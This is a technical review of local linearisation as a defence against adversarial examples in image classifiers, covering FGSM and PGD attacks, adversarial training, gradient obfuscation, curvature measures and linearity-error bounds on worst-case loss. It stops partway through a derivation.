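# Local linearisation of the loss as a defence against adversarial examples, and its relation to certified robustness

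## What does it mean to linearise a loss, and why might it help against attacks?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, limited in size and chosen to make a neural network err. In photographs, the change is often too faint for a person to notice, yet an ordinarily trained classifier will misidentify the object, often with high confidence. Local linearisation defends against such perturbations by training the network so that its loss is nearly a linear function of the input within a small region around each training example. Gradient-based attacks on such a loss are easy to compute, so training against them takes less computation and testing with them is more trustworthy. Near-linearity also limits how far a perturbation can raise the loss. Certified robustness is stricter because it requires a proof that no allowed perturbation changes a correct prediction, which a nearly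 linear loss does not provide by itself.

### The loss as a function of the input

A classifier takes an input $x$, which for an image is a long vector of pixel values, and returns one score per class. These scores, $f_1(x), \dots, f_C(x)$, are the logits, and the network predicts the class with the highest one. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, $p_i(x) = e^{f_i(x)} / \sum_j e^{f_j(x)}$, and the cross-entropy loss for an input whose true class is $y$ is

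$$\ell(x) = -\log p_y(x).$$

The loss is near zero when the network puts almost all its probability on the correct class, and has no upper limit. If the loss is below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, the correct class has more than half the probability, so the prediction must be right.

Training normally holds the data fixed and adjusts the weights. An attacker does the reverse, holding the weights fixed and moving the input, and from that side $\nabla \ell(x)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The usual limit on the attacker is the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\varepsilon$,

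$$B(\varepsilon) = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon\},$$

which lets every pixel move independently by at most $\varepsilon$. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour images in ten classes, the customary perturbation radius is 8/255, or eight steps on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255. The worst-case loss at $x$ is the maximum of $\ell(x+\delta)$ over this ball.

Near $x$, the first-order Taylor approximation replaces the loss by a straight-line function, $\ell(x) + \delta^\top \nabla \ell(x)$. How good is the replacement? Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure the gap for a single perturbation as

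$$g(\delta; x) = \left|\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \delta^\top \nabla \ell(x)\right|$$

and then take its largest value over the ball,

$$\gamma(\varepsilon, x) = \max_{\delta \in B(\varepsilon)} g(\delta; x).$$

They call $\gamma$ the local linearity measure, but it grows as the loss becomes less linear, so "linearity error" describes it better.

The linearity error is related to curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes. The eigenvalues of the input Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) measure curvature at a point, but they can be a poor guide to the linearity error. Many networks use ReLU units, which output $\max(0, z)$, and the logits of such a network are piecewise linear in the input. The Hessian of these logits is therefore zero at almost every point, even where the function bends sharply a short distance away, as Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) point out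 in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*. They avoid this problem by comparing gradients a finite distance apart. The linearity error also avoids it, because it is measured over the whole ball.

### What one gradient step can find

Suppose the linearity error is exactly zero. The attacker then has to maximise $\delta^\top \nabla \ell(x) = \sum_i \delta_i \, \partial_i \ell(x)$ subject to $|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$ for every pixel $i$. No pixel's term depends on any other pixel, so each can be maximised separately, and the best choice is always to move the full distance in the direction that raises the loss: $\delta_i = \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\partial_i \ell(x))$. Adding up the terms gives

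$$\max_{\delta \in B(\varepsilon)} \ell(x+\delta) = \ell(x) + \varepsilon \|\nabla \ell(x)\|_1 ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values. A single gradient computation thus reveals both the worst perturbation and the damage it does.

The sum can be large even when each partial derivative is small, because a CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 inputs. If the partial derivatives have an average size of 0.01, the worst perturbation at 8/255 raises the loss by about 0.96, enough to take a confident correct answer past $\log 2$. It does this by moving each input in the direction that raises the loss, so that thousands of tiny effects add up. If random noise instead moves each input by 8/255, with up and down equally likely, the average change in the loss is zero and the typical change is less than 0.02.

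*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) turned this calculation into an attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which adds $\varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla \ell(x))$ to the input of any network, linear or not. For logistic regression the attack is exact, because the loss depends on the input only through one linear score. The paper's logistic model for telling handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on clean MNIST digits and 99% on FGSM versions with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ (pixel values from 0 to 1). The attack also worked on nonlinear networks. A maxout network, whose units output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed digits.

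The effect grows with the size of the image. According to *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018), at the usual random initialisation individual derivatives shrink like $1/\sqrt{d}$ as the number of inputs $d$ rises, but an $\ell_\infty$ attack adds up the effects of all $d$ of them, so the increase in loss scales like $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$.

When the loss bends inside the ball, one long step can miss the maximum. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several short steps instead and recomputes the gradient after each:

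$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{Proj}_{B(\varepsilon)}\big(\delta + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla \ell(x+\delta))\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and for the $\ell_\infty$ ball the projection clips each $\delta_i$ to the range from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$. Despite the "descent" in its name, PGD increases the loss. It usually starts from a random point in the ball. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted it 100,000 times around individual test images and found that the final loss values clustered tightly with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone will find a much higher loss than PGD does, though they acknowledge that isolated higher peaks may exist.

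### Adversarial training and its price

The same paper gave adversarial training its standard form, a minimisation over the weights $\theta$ wrapped around a maximisation over perturbations:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in B(\varepsilon)} \ell(x+\delta; y, \theta) \right].$$

At each update, the training procedure runs an attack on the current batch, replaces the clean inputs with the perturbed ones, and takes an ordinary gradient step on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the exact maximum, because the gradient at the worst perturbation is then a valid descent direction for the min-max problem. Neither condition holds for real networks, since ReLU units have kinks and PGD only approximates the maximum. Mądry and colleagues rely instead on observing that the adversarial loss falls steadily in practice.

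Each PGD step needs its own backward pass through the network, so training with $k$ steps takes roughly $k+1$ backward passes per update, compared with one in ordinary training. Qin and colleagues used 30 steps for their adversarially trained baseline on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

Using FGSM for the inner problem saves computation, because it treats the loss as linear and solves the linear problem exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues did this in 2014 and cut the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, but that figure measures resistance only to the attack used in training. Mądry and colleagues found that at large radii, networks trained on FGSM examples learn to handle that narrow set of inputs and show no robustness against PGD. At small radii, the loss is often linear enough across the ball that FGSM and PGD find similar perturbations, so FGSM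 is a reasonable attack to train against. A linearity penalty is meant to make the linear approximation hold at the radius of interest, where a short attack should then be able to replace a long one.

### Gradient obfuscation

A small experiment by Qin and colleagues shows what goes wrong when the approximation fails. They trained the same architecture on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of PGD steps, then tested each network against a strong multi-step attack that targets every wrong class in turn.

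With one or two steps in training, the networks still classified about 84% of clean images correctly, but under the strong attack their accuracy was zero. Four steps were enough to lift it to 45.9%, and quadrupling the number to 16 added only another 0.2 points. The networks trained with one or two steps had acquired a jagged loss surface on which short attacks failed, while adversarial perturbations remained everywhere. This is gradient obfuscation. (When the collapse comes suddenly in the middle of single-step training, it goes by the name of catastrophic overfitting.)

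In a toy case, the loss has a single input, is perfectly flat at $x$, and has a tall, narrow ridge at a distance of $0.8\varepsilon$. The gradient at $x$ is zero, so it gives FGSM no direction, and PGD finds the ridge only if its random start lands on the slope. The linearity error at $x$ is the full height of the ridge. A penalty on $\gamma$ therefore acts directly on the ridge that these attacks can miss, whereas a penalty on the gradient at $x$ would leave it unchanged. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues likewise warn that small gradients can make a network hard to attack with gradient-based methods while leaving it just as vulnerable.

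Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) introduced the term in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, where they used it more narrowly, for defences whose design destroys the gradient. Some insert operations with no usable derivative, others randomise the network or its input, and others chain so many computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, seven relied on such effects. New attacks broke six completely and the seventh partially. PGD-based adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscation.

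Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs: a one-step attack beats an iterative one, an attack without access to the gradient beats one with it, random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss, a larger radius does not raise the success rate, and an attack with no size limit fails to reach 100% success. They cautioned that these signs do not characterise every case, but many later papers treated the absence of all five as proof that a defence was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues against this practice for the same reason, using defences that inject random noise as evidence.

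### Attacks bound the worst case from below, verifiers from above

These failures can happen because an attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Any perturbation it finds is in the ball, but another may give a higher loss. Finding the true maximum is NP-hard, which in practice rules out exact search on large networks. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, call the difference between the true adversarial risk and the measured one the model's "obscurity" to that attack. This difference can make up most of the true risk. One ImageNet defence, a denoising network placed in front of the classifier, kept 75% accuracy under its original evaluation and 0% under theirs. For such cases they used SPSA, an attack that needs no gradient. It compares the loss at pairs of points a finite distance apart, in random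 directions, so it can detect changes that the gradient at a single point does not show.

A verifier instead computes an upper bound on the worst-case loss. It replaces the attacker's problem with a relaxation, an easier problem whose maximum can be computed and is never lower than the true one. If the bound is below $\log 2$, no perturbation in the ball can change a correct prediction, and the input counts as certified. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the network may be vulnerable there or the relaxation may be too loose. Uesato and colleagues describe certified training as an attempt to reduce this looseness by shaping the network so that the relaxed maximum is close to the true one.

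In terms of accuracy, for any network and radius,

$$\text{certified robustness} \;\le\; \text{true robustness} \;\le\; \text{empirical robustness}.$$

Measured accuracy under attack depends on how strong the attack is. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. Each score is an upper bound on the network's accuracy under worst-case perturbations, which is unknown.

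By the definition of the linearity error $\gamma(\varepsilon, x)$, the worst-case loss is at most $\ell(x) + \varepsilon\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_1 + \gamma(\varepsilon, x)$. Computing $\gamma$ exactly requires maximising an irregular function over the ball, so Qin and colleagues estimate it with 50 steps of PGD. This estimate may underestimate the maximum but cannot overestimate it, so the resulting bound, unlike a verifier's, is not a proof.

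### Too linear, or not linear enough?

This seems to conflict with the best-known explanation of why adversarial examples exist. Goodfellow and colleagues blamed them on models "being too linear, rather than too nonlinear". They argued that designers choose ReLU and similar units because near-linear networks are easy to train, but that in high dimensions, small changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in a linear function's output, even when its weights are moderate. Four years later, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues wrote that linearity of the loss is instead beneficial, and they built a defence on it.

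The two papers are about different quantities, slope and curvature. Slope is the size of the gradient at $x$, and curvature is how fast the gradient changes. "Linear" means that the curvature is low, but the slope can be any size.

Suppose the input has one dimension and the loss at distance $\alpha$ from $x$ is $\ell(x) + s\alpha + \tfrac{1}{2}\nu\alpha^2$, with slope $s$ and curvature $\nu$. Suppose also that the prediction flips once the loss has risen by 1. With $s = 1$ and no curvature, the attacker must move the input by a distance of 1. Raising the curvature to 2 reduces that distance to 0.62. Keeping the curvature at zero but raising the slope to 4 reduces it to 0.25. Higher slope and higher curvature both make the attack easier, and reducing one does not require increasing the other.

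Theory on untrained networks supports this. In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) study networks with random weights and a single output whose sign gives the predicted class. For an input vector of length $\sqrt{d}$, the output and the length of the gradient are both of constant order, while the curvature (for smooth activations) shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{d}$. A step of constant length along the gradient, only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the length of the input, therefore flips the sign. They regard this as theoretical confirmation of the 2014 hypothesis. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves a similar result for a wider class of activations, in networks of two or more layers.

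In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) study deep random ReLU networks of fixed depth. They show that an adversarial example must exist near an input if the gradient there is large and barely changes over the distance needed to bring the output to zero. Conversely, they prove that if the depth grows fast enough with the input dimension, a random network computes a nearly constant function and adversarial examples disappear. A constant function is perfectly linear, but it is safe because its slope is zero.

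Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks are as linear as random ones. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that images and their FGSM versions lie on different linear pieces of the network, with more breaks along the FGSM direction than along random ones, and concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation. That seems too strong, because a ReLU network can cross many breaks while its gradient hardly changes, and the proofs for random networks allow for this. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues provide stronger evidence against linearity. On an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 4/255, FGSM left 38.0% accuracy and 20 steps of PGD left 0.2%. If the loss had been close to linear across the ball, the extra steps would have gained very little. So the gradient of an ordinary network does point in a damaging direction, as the 2014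 paper claimed, but the loss also bends, which makes the network much more vulnerable.

The remedy that Goodfellow and colleagues had in mind is similar to local linearisation. A network with a hidden layer can be flat around every training example and still give different examples different labels, because its output can change between them, which a single linear function cannot do. They called for training methods that produce models whose behaviour is "more locally stable". A penalty on the linearity error encourages something similar. It also limits the slope indirectly, because cross-entropy never falls below zero, so a loss that is both low and nearly linear across the ball cannot be steep.

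## Does adversarial training make the loss more linear?

Measurements around individual images show that adversarial training with a strong enough attack leaves the loss much closer to linear than ordinary training does. The adversarial training objective has no term for linearity; it lowers the loss at perturbed inputs, and loss surfaces of many shapes could achieve that. The measurements motivated penalising non-linearity directly, but they do not show whether linearity makes a network robust or only accompanies robustness.

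### Curvature before and after

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image classifier, for 20 epochs on adversarial examples after it had gone through ordinary training on CIFAR-10. They generated the examples with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps towards the nearest decision boundary. They fine-tuned the network rather than training it from scratch to help separate the effect of the adversarial examples from the other effects of a long training run.

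They then computed the curvature profile, the sorted list of all 3,072 eigenvalues of the input Hessian, and averaged it over 100 random test images. Only a few eigenvalues were large, so the loss bent sharply in a few directions and very little in the rest. Fine-tuning greatly reduced the curvature. The same happened on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

Writing out the full Hessian would mean storing more than nine million entries per image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead computed its product with a direction $z$ from two gradients,

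$$Hz \approx \frac{\nabla \ell(x + hz) - \nabla \ell(x)}{h},$$

and kept the step $h$ finite. The saving in computation was only part of the reason. Because the logits of a ReLU network are piecewise linear, the only curvature left in the loss at almost any point comes from the softmax and the cross-entropy:

$$\nabla^2 \ell(x) = J^\top \left(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top\right) J,$$

where $J$ holds the derivatives of the logits with respect to the input and $p$ is the vector of class probabilities. When the network is confident, nearly all the probability is on one class and the matrix in brackets is close to zero. An ordinary network could therefore have a tiny Hessian at an image even though its gradient is completely different a few pixel steps away. Comparing gradients a finite distance apart picks up that difference.

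The change in curvature also reduced how much an attacker gains from extra computation. At a radius of 4/255, fine-tuning raised accuracy under FGSM from 38.0% to 61.0%, and accuracy under 20 steps of PGD from 0.2% to 56.9%. The gap in accuracy between the weak attack and the strong one shrank from 37.8 percentage points to 4.1.

Low curvature explains this. Both attacks use only the sign of the gradient in each pixel. If the gradient barely changes across the ball, those signs stay the same, and every PGD step repeats the move that FGSM made at the start. Given enough steps, PGD ends in the same corner of the ball as FGSM. On a curved loss, many signs flip partway, so FGSM keeps pushing those pixels in a direction that has stopped raising the loss, while PGD corrects its course. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the result somewhat paradoxical: the fine-tuned network is more robust, but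 also easier to fool, in the sense that a simple attack does nearly as well as an elaborate one. (A small gap is not proof of linearity, since a surface that defeated every gradient attack would also produce one.)

They also found that fine-tuning brings the gradient closer to the direction of greatest curvature. Over 1,000 test images, the average cosine between the two rose from 0.43 to 0.90. For two random directions in a space of this size, it would be about 0.02. One likely explanation is that the remaining curvature comes mostly from the loss function. With two classes, the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m(x)})$, where $m(x)$ is the difference in logits. If $m(x)$ is exactly linear, the gradient of the loss and its only direction of curvature both lie along $\nabla m$, so their cosine is 1.

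### The linearity error and the number of attack steps

Qin and colleagues tracked the linearity error $\gamma$ on the training images throughout training, in the same CIFAR-10 experiment that revealed gradient obfuscation in networks trained with one or two PGD steps. They used a 28-layer wide residual network (Wide-ResNet-28-10) and a radius of 8/255.

| PGD steps in training | Linearity error $\gamma$ (order of magnitude) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under multi-targeted attack |
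|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 84.42% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 10 | 83.67% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 87.70% | 45.91% |
| 8 | 0.1 | 87.20% | 46.03% |
| 16 | 0.1 | 86.78% | 46.14% |

These values are in the same units as the loss, so they can be compared with $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, the loss below which a prediction must be correct. An error of 0.1 is small by comparison. With an error of 10, the linear approximation is almost useless for predicting the loss elsewhere in the ball, since a loss of 10 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000 on the correct class. PGD can underestimate $\gamma$ but not overestimate it, so the low values are less certain than the high ones.

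Adversarial training can therefore make the loss either more or less linear. A one-step attack uses the gradient at $x$ to choose a single point at which to test the loss. Training can reduce the loss at that point by lowering it throughout the ball, or by bending the loss surface so that the gradient leads to a harmless point. Bending the surface is less effective against an attack that recomputes its gradient several times, and in this experiment four steps were enough to avoid the problem. The pattern also holds on test images, where Qin and colleagues found much higher values of $\gamma$ after two-step training than after 20-step training.

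The table is limited as evidence that linearity brings robustness, though, because its five networks fall into two groups with nothing in between. The three networks that did not collapse differ by less than a quarter of a percentage point in robust accuracy, so the comparison cannot show whether an even more linear loss would make such a network more robust.

### Cause or companion?

*Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) replaces the usual adversarial loss with an upper bound that penalises how far the logits move under attack but has no explicit curvature penalty. Adding this bound to existing fast training methods made the networks more robust, and several measures showed that the loss also became smoother with respect to perturbations. You and Lee conclude that the smoother loss is the likely source of the improvement, but the result is a correlation, and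 limiting the movement of the logits could produce both the robustness and the smoothness.

*Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations* (Harrington, DuTell and colleagues, 2023) suggests that straightness and robustness do not always occur together, although it uses "curvature" in a different sense. It studies how a network's internal representation, $x_t$, changes over successive video frames. Curvature here is the angle between one change, $x_t - x_{t-1}$, and the next, averaged over the video, so it is zero when the representation moves in a straight line. This measure uses neither the loss nor a Hessian, and the path follows natural motion rather than an attack.

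Adversarially trained image classifiers had straighter paths than their ordinary counterparts, and most had straighter paths than the raw pixels. In segmentation networks, which assign a label to every pixel, adversarial training made little difference. VOneNet, whose first layers imitate the visual cortex, reportedly resists attacks better than a standard convolutional network, but its later layers do not straighten the path. Harrington and colleagues infer that adversarial training, rather than robustness itself, produces straight representations. VOneNet is imperfect evidence for this because it adds random noise to its early layers, and randomness can obfuscate gradients.

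A more direct test is to reduce the non-linearity and see whether robustness improves. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did this with CURE, which penalises the change in the input gradient over a finite step and does not train on perturbed images. During fine-tuning, curvature fell and accuracy under attack rose, and the final curvature profile closely resembled that of the adversarially fine-tuned network. They argue from this that lower curvature causes the gain in robustness and is "not a mere by-product" of adversarial training.

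CURE matched adversarial training less closely in robustness. At 8/255, under 20 steps of PGD, the ResNet-18 trained with CURE had 36.3% accuracy, compared with a published 43.7% for adversarial training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that their penalty may miss effects beyond second order, or that they had not found the best settings.

Qin and colleagues found a sharper contrast between two networks, each trained with two PGD steps per update. For one network, the steps maximised the loss. For the other, they maximised the linearity error, which was then penalised. Under the strongest attack, the adversarially trained network had 0% accuracy and the other had 44.5%. So reducing the linearity error can prevent the collapse in accuracy that a weak training attack causes. But neither experiment fully isolates the effect of curvature, because a penalty on non-linearity can also reduce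 the slope of the loss.

### Changing the activation function

Another way to vary curvature is to change the activation function, the non-linear function that each unit applies to its input. Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, define an activation's curvature as the maximum of its second derivative. For a two-layer network $f(x) = w_2^\top \sigma(W_1 x)$, the Hessian with respect to the input is

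$$\nabla_x^2 f(x) = W_1^\top \, \mathrm{diag}\big(\sigma''(W_1 x) \odot w_2\big) \, W_1,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. A larger $\sigma''$ therefore tends to mean a larger input Hessian. Singla and colleagues checked this on adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks and found that the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian was indeed higher for activations with higher curvature.

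They then compared robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of up to 8/255, training with 10 steps of PGD and testing with 20 steps and five restarts. The smooth activations, from highest to lowest maximum curvature, were LiSHT, GELU and SiLU. ReLU has a kink at zero, so its curvature has no finite maximum.

| Activation | Maximum second derivative | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images, end of training | Robust accuracy, test images, best checkpoint |
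|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | none | 82.46% | 49.25% | 51.06% |
| LiSHT | 2.0 | 92.27% | 47.21% | 50.31% |
| GELU | 0.8 | 65.45% | 49.31% | 50.15% |
| SiLU | 0.5 | 56.15% | 48.91% | 49.41% |

Low curvature almost removes the accuracy gap between training and test images, but mainly by lowering accuracy on the training images. It also reduces robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack on test images declines late in training while accuracy on the training images keeps rising. When each network is taken at its best checkpoint, the SiLU activation performs slightly worse than LiSHT.

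Low curvature was more useful on CIFAR-100. SiLU finished training with 24.29% robust accuracy, compared with 18.81% for ReLU and 18.62% for LiSHT. Much of that advantage came from avoiding overfitting, since ReLU had 25.91% and SiLU 25.82% at the best checkpoint. LiSHT still trailed there at 22.48%.

Lower curvature does not always give higher robustness, even within a single family of activations. Singla and colleagues tested $x \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(\beta x)$, whose maximum second derivative is $\beta/2$, on CIFAR-10. Raising $\beta$ from 0.5 to 10 increased robust test accuracy at the end of training from 45.24% to 50.63%, while the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images grew from 1.76 to 38.57 points. They say they do not prove a monotonic relationship between activation curvature and robustness, and their results contradict one.

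*Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Su and Zhu, 2026) extends the sweep to much higher curvature. It uses three related families of activations, including the one Singla and colleagues varied, and tests with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. Robust accuracy rises until the maximum second derivative reaches about 4, peaks between 4 and 10, and then falls. The pattern recurs with two architectures, two datasets and three adversarial training methods, although each setting had only one training run. On CIFAR-10, the best activation, with a maximum second derivative of 7, reached 54.79% robust accuracy, compared with 51.37% for ReLU and 48.08% for Swish (another name for SiLU). The best value in the earlier sweep, $\beta = 10$, corresponds to a maximum second derivative of 5, which is also between 4 and 10.

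Yu and colleagues' explanation concerns the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's weights, not its inputs. They report that the diagonal of the Hessian is smallest when the activation's maximum is between 4 and 10, and they link flatness over the weights to better performance on new data. They measured the Hessian on networks with ordinary training, although it is meant to explain the robustness of adversarially trained ones. The result therefore gives no direct evidence on whether the loss is linear in the input.

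They attribute the drop in robustness at low curvature to a lack of expressive power, which cannot be right in the strict sense, because every curvature setting allows the same functions. Changing the setting $\alpha$ in these families turns $\sigma(x)$ into $\sigma(\alpha x)/\alpha$, and dividing the weights and bias into each unit by $\alpha$ and multiplying the weights out of it by $\alpha$ undoes the change. The setting must therefore affect robustness by changing which functions training finds, for example because the initial scale of the weights and the penalty on large weights favour some functions over others. For the same reason, the activation controls the linearity of the trained loss only indirectly.

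### Low curvature without a small slope

*Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) comes closer to separating the effect of curvature from that of gradient size. It compares networks with nearly the same clean accuracy, about 77%, under PGD attacks that limit the Euclidean length of the perturbation. With a limit of 0.2, the ordinary network kept 16.1% accuracy, and a network designed to have low curvature with respect to its input kept only 17.7%. A penalty on the size of the gradient raised accuracy to 38.1%, and adversarial training raised it to 45.0%. Combining low curvature with the gradient penalty worked about as well as adversarial training.

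On this evidence, low curvature alone gives very little protection. The gradient penalty does not isolate the effect of slope, because reducing the slope can also lower curvature. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that a gradient penalty and adversarial training each reduced normalised curvature (curvature relative to the size of the gradient) by more than three orders of magnitude. The adversarially trained network had slightly higher curvature than the one trained with the gradient penalty.

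Low curvature gave a poor result, whereas Qin and colleagues obtained 44.5% by penalising only the linearity error. The attacks and networks differ, but the two quantities also constrain the slope differently. A network can have low curvature relative to its gradient and still have a steep loss. The linearity error is an absolute amount of loss, measured over the whole ball, so keeping both it and the loss at $x$ small also limits the slope.

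## What does a small linearity error imply about the worst-case loss?

If the loss is nearly linear in a ball around an input, its value and gradient at that input limit how high it can rise within the ball (Qin et al., Proposition 4.1). For cross-entropy, a small linearity error also limits the gradient, so a loss that is low at the input and nearly linear around it cannot become high within the ball.

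### A bound from the triangle inequality

Take any perturbation $\delta$ in $B(\varepsilon)$. Adding and subtracting the linear term gives

$$\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) = \delta^\top \nabla \ell(x) + \big[\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \delta^\top \nabla \ell(x)\big].$$

The absolute value of the bracket is $g(\delta; x)$, which by definition is at most $\gamma(\varepsilon, x)$. The triangle inequality then gives the proposition:

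$$|\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x)| \le |\delta^\top \nabla \ell(x)| + \gamma(\varepsilon, x).$$

The linear term is largest at the FGSM perturbation, where it equals $\varepsilon\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_1$, so

$$\max_{\delta \in B(\varepsilon)} \ell(x+\delta) \le \ell(x) + \varepsilon\|\nabla \ell(x)\|_1 + \gamma(\varepsilon, x).$$

The linear term and the linearity error may peak at different perturbations, in which case the true worst-case loss is below the bound. In logistic regression, the same perturbation maximises both whenever the model classifies the input correctly, so the bound is exact.

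If the bound is below $\log 2 \approx 0.693$, the correct class keeps more than half the probability, so the prediction cannot change. With two classes, a loss above $\log 2$ means the prediction is wrong. With ten classes, an input whose bound exceeds $\log 2$ may still be safe, because the correct class can have the highest probability at just above 1/10, and so the prediction can be right at any loss up to $\log 10 \approx 2.30$.

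Suppose that a CIFAR-10 image has a clean loss of 0.20, that its gradient has an $\ell_1$ norm of 6, and that the linearity error at 8/255 is 0.05. Then the worst-case loss is at most

$$0.20 + \tfrac{8}{255} \times 6 + 0.05 \approx 0.44.$$

This bound is below 0.693, so the prediction holds throughout the ball, and the correct class keeps a probability of at least 64%. The linearity error could rise to 0.30 before the bound crossed the threshold. With an error of 10, the order of magnitude after one- or two-step adversarial training, the bound would be about 10.4 and would not rule out misclassification. The calculation is a proof only if it uses the true maximum $\gamma$, because an estimate may be too low.

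The linearity error also limits how far a one-step attack can fall short of the worst-case loss. The loss at the FGSM perturbation is at least $\ell(x) + \varepsilon\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_1 - \gamma$, because it can fall below the linear approximation by no more than $\gamma$. FGSM therefore comes within $2\gamma$ of the worst-case loss. In the example, it finds a loss of at least 0.34, and no attack can find one above 0.44. Upward deviations from the linear approximation raise the limit on the worst-case loss, and downward deviations along the FGSM direction make the attack underestimate that loss.

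### Slope, linearity error and the room left for the loss to rise

Two months before Qin and colleagues, Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, derived almost the same inequality for perturbations measured in any norm. Their error term, $\omega(\varepsilon)$, counts only upward deviations and takes the largest value over all images as well as all perturbations. Let $\ell_0$ be a loss below which the prediction is always correct. Their result then guarantees that no perturbation of size below $\varepsilon$ can fool the network if

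$$\varepsilon\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_* + \omega(\varepsilon) \le \ell_0 - \ell(x).$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm, which is the $\ell_1$ norm for $\ell_\infty$ attacks and the Euclidean norm for Euclidean ones.

The right-hand side is the room left for the loss to rise, and a defence that shrinks the gradient may shrink this room too. For example, dividing all the logits by a large number makes the gradient small, but it also pushes the class probabilities towards equality, which removes the room. The order of the logits stays the same, so exactly the same perturbations fool the network as before. Finlay and Oberman give this as one explanation of why defences based on small gradients have failed.

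They also measured both terms on CIFAR-10 networks, using a margin loss (the highest output for a wrong class minus the output for the correct one) instead of cross-entropy. The slope term below is the average gradient length times a perturbation length of 0.5, and the error term is their estimate of $\omega$ at the same length.

| Training | Slope term | Estimated linearity error |
|---|---|---|
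| Ordinary | 1.53 | 1.80 |
| Adversarial, 7 PGD steps at 8/255 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Penalty on the squared gradient length | 0.18 | 0.02 |

In the ordinary network, the linearity error is larger than the slope term. Both kinds of robust training reduce the error about ninetyfold but the slope term only about eightfold, so the slope term then makes up most of the bound.

A small gradient alone is weak evidence of safety. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* reports that ten-step PGD failed against an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 on 0.25% of ImageNet images. The average $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient was 0.030 on those images, compared with 3,021 on the images where the attack succeeded. AutoAttack still reduced the network's accuracy to 0.00%. The gradient on those few images could explain almost none of the rise in loss under AutoAttack, so nearly all of it must have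 come from the linearity error.

A comparison of two robust ImageNet networks in the same paper supports the same conclusion. One was trained adversarially and the other with a gradient penalty. Their gradients had the same average length at clean images, 0.31, but under AutoAttack the adversarially trained network kept 56.2% accuracy and the other 51.6%. The network trained with the gradient penalty had more than twice the average linearity error, and its gradient grew faster along the attack direction. The linearity error for each image is an average over random points in the ball, and it varies so much between images that the averages across images are only a rough guide.

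### Why penalising the linearity error can be enough

Proposition 4.1 has both a gradient term and a linearity error, which suggests that a defence must penalise both. Qin and colleagues argue that the linearity error is a sufficient penalty by itself, provided that training also keeps the clean loss low. Their argument uses a quadratic model of the loss,

$$\ell(x+\delta) = \ell(x) + \delta^\top\nabla\ell(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top G\,\delta + \rho(\delta),$$

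where $G$ is the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix and $\rho(\delta)$ is whatever the model leaves out. For cross-entropy, $G = J^\top(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top)J$, where $J$ again holds the derivatives of the logits. This is the Hessian that the loss would have if the logits were exactly linear in the input. Rearranging the model gives

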